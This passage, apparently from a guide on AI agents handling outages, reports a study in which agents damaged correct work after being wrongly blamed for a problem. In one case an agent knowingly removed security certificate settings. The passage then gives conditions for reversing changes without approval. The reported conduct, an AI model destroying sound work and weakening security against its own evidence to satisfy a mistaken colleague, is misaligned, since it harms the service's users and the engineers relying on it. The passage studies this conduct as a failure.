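Agents may also reverse a sound change because someone wrongly blames it for a problem. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 recent models on 365 tasks in which a message or document wrongly blamed correct work for a later problem. The worst model damaged the work in 60% of runs. One agent recognised that removing a security certificate's settings would disable secure connections to a website, then removed them anyway. Stronger models often damaged the work after finding evidence that it was correct.

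The researchers deliberately made the decisive facts unavailable to the agents, so agents with a full change record might do better. But the situation is realistic, because worried colleagues in an outage often blame the most recent change. A check in the software around the agent, based on signals from each run, reduced the harm by 74%.

An agent can reasonably reverse a change without approval if all of these are true:

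- The record shows that the change reached the failing machines before the failure began.
- The change was not a security fix, and the old value does not weaken a safeguard.
- The old value still works with the current programs and data.
- The agent can put the new value back if the reversal doesn't help.

Under these rules, an agent could have restored the 30-second timeout that Saturday without approval, though it needed approval to shorten it. It should make one attempt and then call an engineer, because further guesses would add changes to an outage that people are trying to understand.

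The agent also has to confirm that the reversal worked. Zhao and colleagues point out that confirmation that the system accepted a command does not show that the service has recovered. At the shop, the agent should check that customers are paying once per order and that the queue of delayed payments is back to its usual length. It should enter the reversal in the change record immediately, so that an engineer who joins later doesn't mistake it for the change that triggered the incident.
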